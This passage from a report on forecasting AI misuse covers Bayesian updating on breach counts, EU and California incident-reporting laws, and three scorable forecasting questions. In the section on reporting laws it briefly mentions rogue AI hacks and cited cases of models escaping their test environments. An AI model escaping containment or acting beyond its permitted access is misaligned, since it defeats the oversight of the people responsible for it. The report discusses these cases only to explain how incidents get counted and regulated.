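An outside count, such as a privacy regulator's breach reports, might also jump. If this happens in 60% of years when AI-assisted hacking grows and 15% of years when it doesn't, then 153 of the 255 years with growth remain, along with about 55 of the 364 without, and the estimate rises to 74%. The outside count raises the estimate more than the takedown report did because there are fewer other explanations for it.

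The calculation assumes that the two counts rise for separate reasons. If an FBI alert in the same month had prompted both the company and the victims to look harder, the regulator's count might jump 40% of the time even with no growth in hacking, and the estimate would be only 51%. Looking for an event that could have raised both counts is usually more useful than refining any of the percentages.

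None of this changes a forecast about organization much, because a regulator's breach count doesn't include who the hackers were. To inform that forecast, the second record would have to be something like arrests or court cases with named roles.

### What the reporting laws will publish

Mandatory incident reports would reduce guesswork, and a few laws already require them. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 73 adds a duty to tell national authorities about serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, mostly until December 2027.

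Neither article will produce a public count of misuse. The Act doesn't require the reports to be published, and Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has a duty to combine the two sets. Most misuse would not appear in the reports anyway, since a nudify bot on Telegram, for example, is neither a high-risk system nor a leading model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the reports confidential. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without company names, which will probably be the first official count of AI incidents under a law of this kind.

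The number in the summary is likely to be very small, because under SB 53 theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The law therefore didn't cover the breach of Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported criticism from Scott Wiener, the legislator behind SB 53 and an earlier, broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The summary would also leave out a gang that used a chatbot to rob thousands of pensioners.

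New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that include incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how officials should triage incoming reports among the questions California still has to settle, so what counts as one incident may change during the first years.

The reporting duty may also expand. On November 18, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting, and cited dozens of recent cases of models escaping test environments. If the legislature agrees, the count could rise from two or three to several dozen in a year without any change in how AI systems behave. Forecasters should tie their question to one version of the law.

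### Forecasts already on record

Most published forecasts of AI misuse are too vague to score. Britain's NCSC expects that AI will almost certainly increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats through 2027. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) takes this assessment as its starting point. The assessment is probably correct, but a rise of any size would confirm it. The paper's own forecast is a little more specific. It describes AI agents as reducing the time, skill and cost of each phase of an attack, and predicts that the time between an intruder's first foothold and the damage will keep shrinking. Incident responders measure that time, so forecasters could check the prediction.

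In January 2026 Mylius told Booth to expect "lots more cyber attacks" causing significant total losses "in the very near future". The autumn's events appear to match that forecast, but it gave no date or amount, so it is hard to know what would have counted as a failure. Cotra's forecast of time horizons had a number, a range and a deadline, and within seven weeks Cotra could tell that it was probably wrong.

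### Three questions to forecast

Each question below has a source that already publishes the relevant information, and a rule for handling changes to the record. The starting estimates are judgments, and forecasters should expect to revise them.

1. By July 31, 2027, will AISI report that an open-weight model has solved Zero Energy? The answer is yes if AISI publishes a result in which a model that anyone can download completes the network at least once without human help. The question is void if AISI retires the test before trying an open-weight model on it. The starting estimate is 45%. The usual gap points to some time between April and July, but AISI needs time to test and write up a model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed the hardest of the networks it faced in December.

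2. Will AI-related losses exceed 6% of all losses in the FBI's internet crime report for 2026? The share for 2025 was 4.3%. The question closes on June 30, 2027, and the answer comes from dividing the report's AI-related losses by its total. It is void if the FBI drops the category or changes what it covers. A new name alone doesn't matter, which is worth stating because the bureau has begun to write "super intelligence" for AI. The starting estimate is 55%, mainly because a year of publicity will have taught more victims to mention AI.

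3. By December 31, 2027, will a court record document a person's progression from AI pranks to organized misuse? The answer is yes if a public indictment, plea or judgment describes a defendant who first used AI for hoaxes or sexual images without payment, and later sold such misuse as a service or joined a group with divided roles. The first act must date from 2023 or later, which excludes the swatter Alan Filion. The starting estimate is 20%.

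The FBI question uses a share because the dollar total would probably rise even if AI's part in fraud stayed the same, since losses of all kinds grew by 26% in 2025. A yes could still mean either more AI fraud or more talk about AI, so it should change a forecaster's estimate about as much as the company's doubled cases did in the worked example.

Of the three questions, only the court question is about organization. A yes would be much stronger evidence than a no, because it would document a case of the escalation path that people commonly assume. Such a case could exist without appearing in public court records, since many of the people who make these images are minors, whose records are usually closed, and prosecutors have little reason to describe unpaid pranks when they can charge a paid crime.
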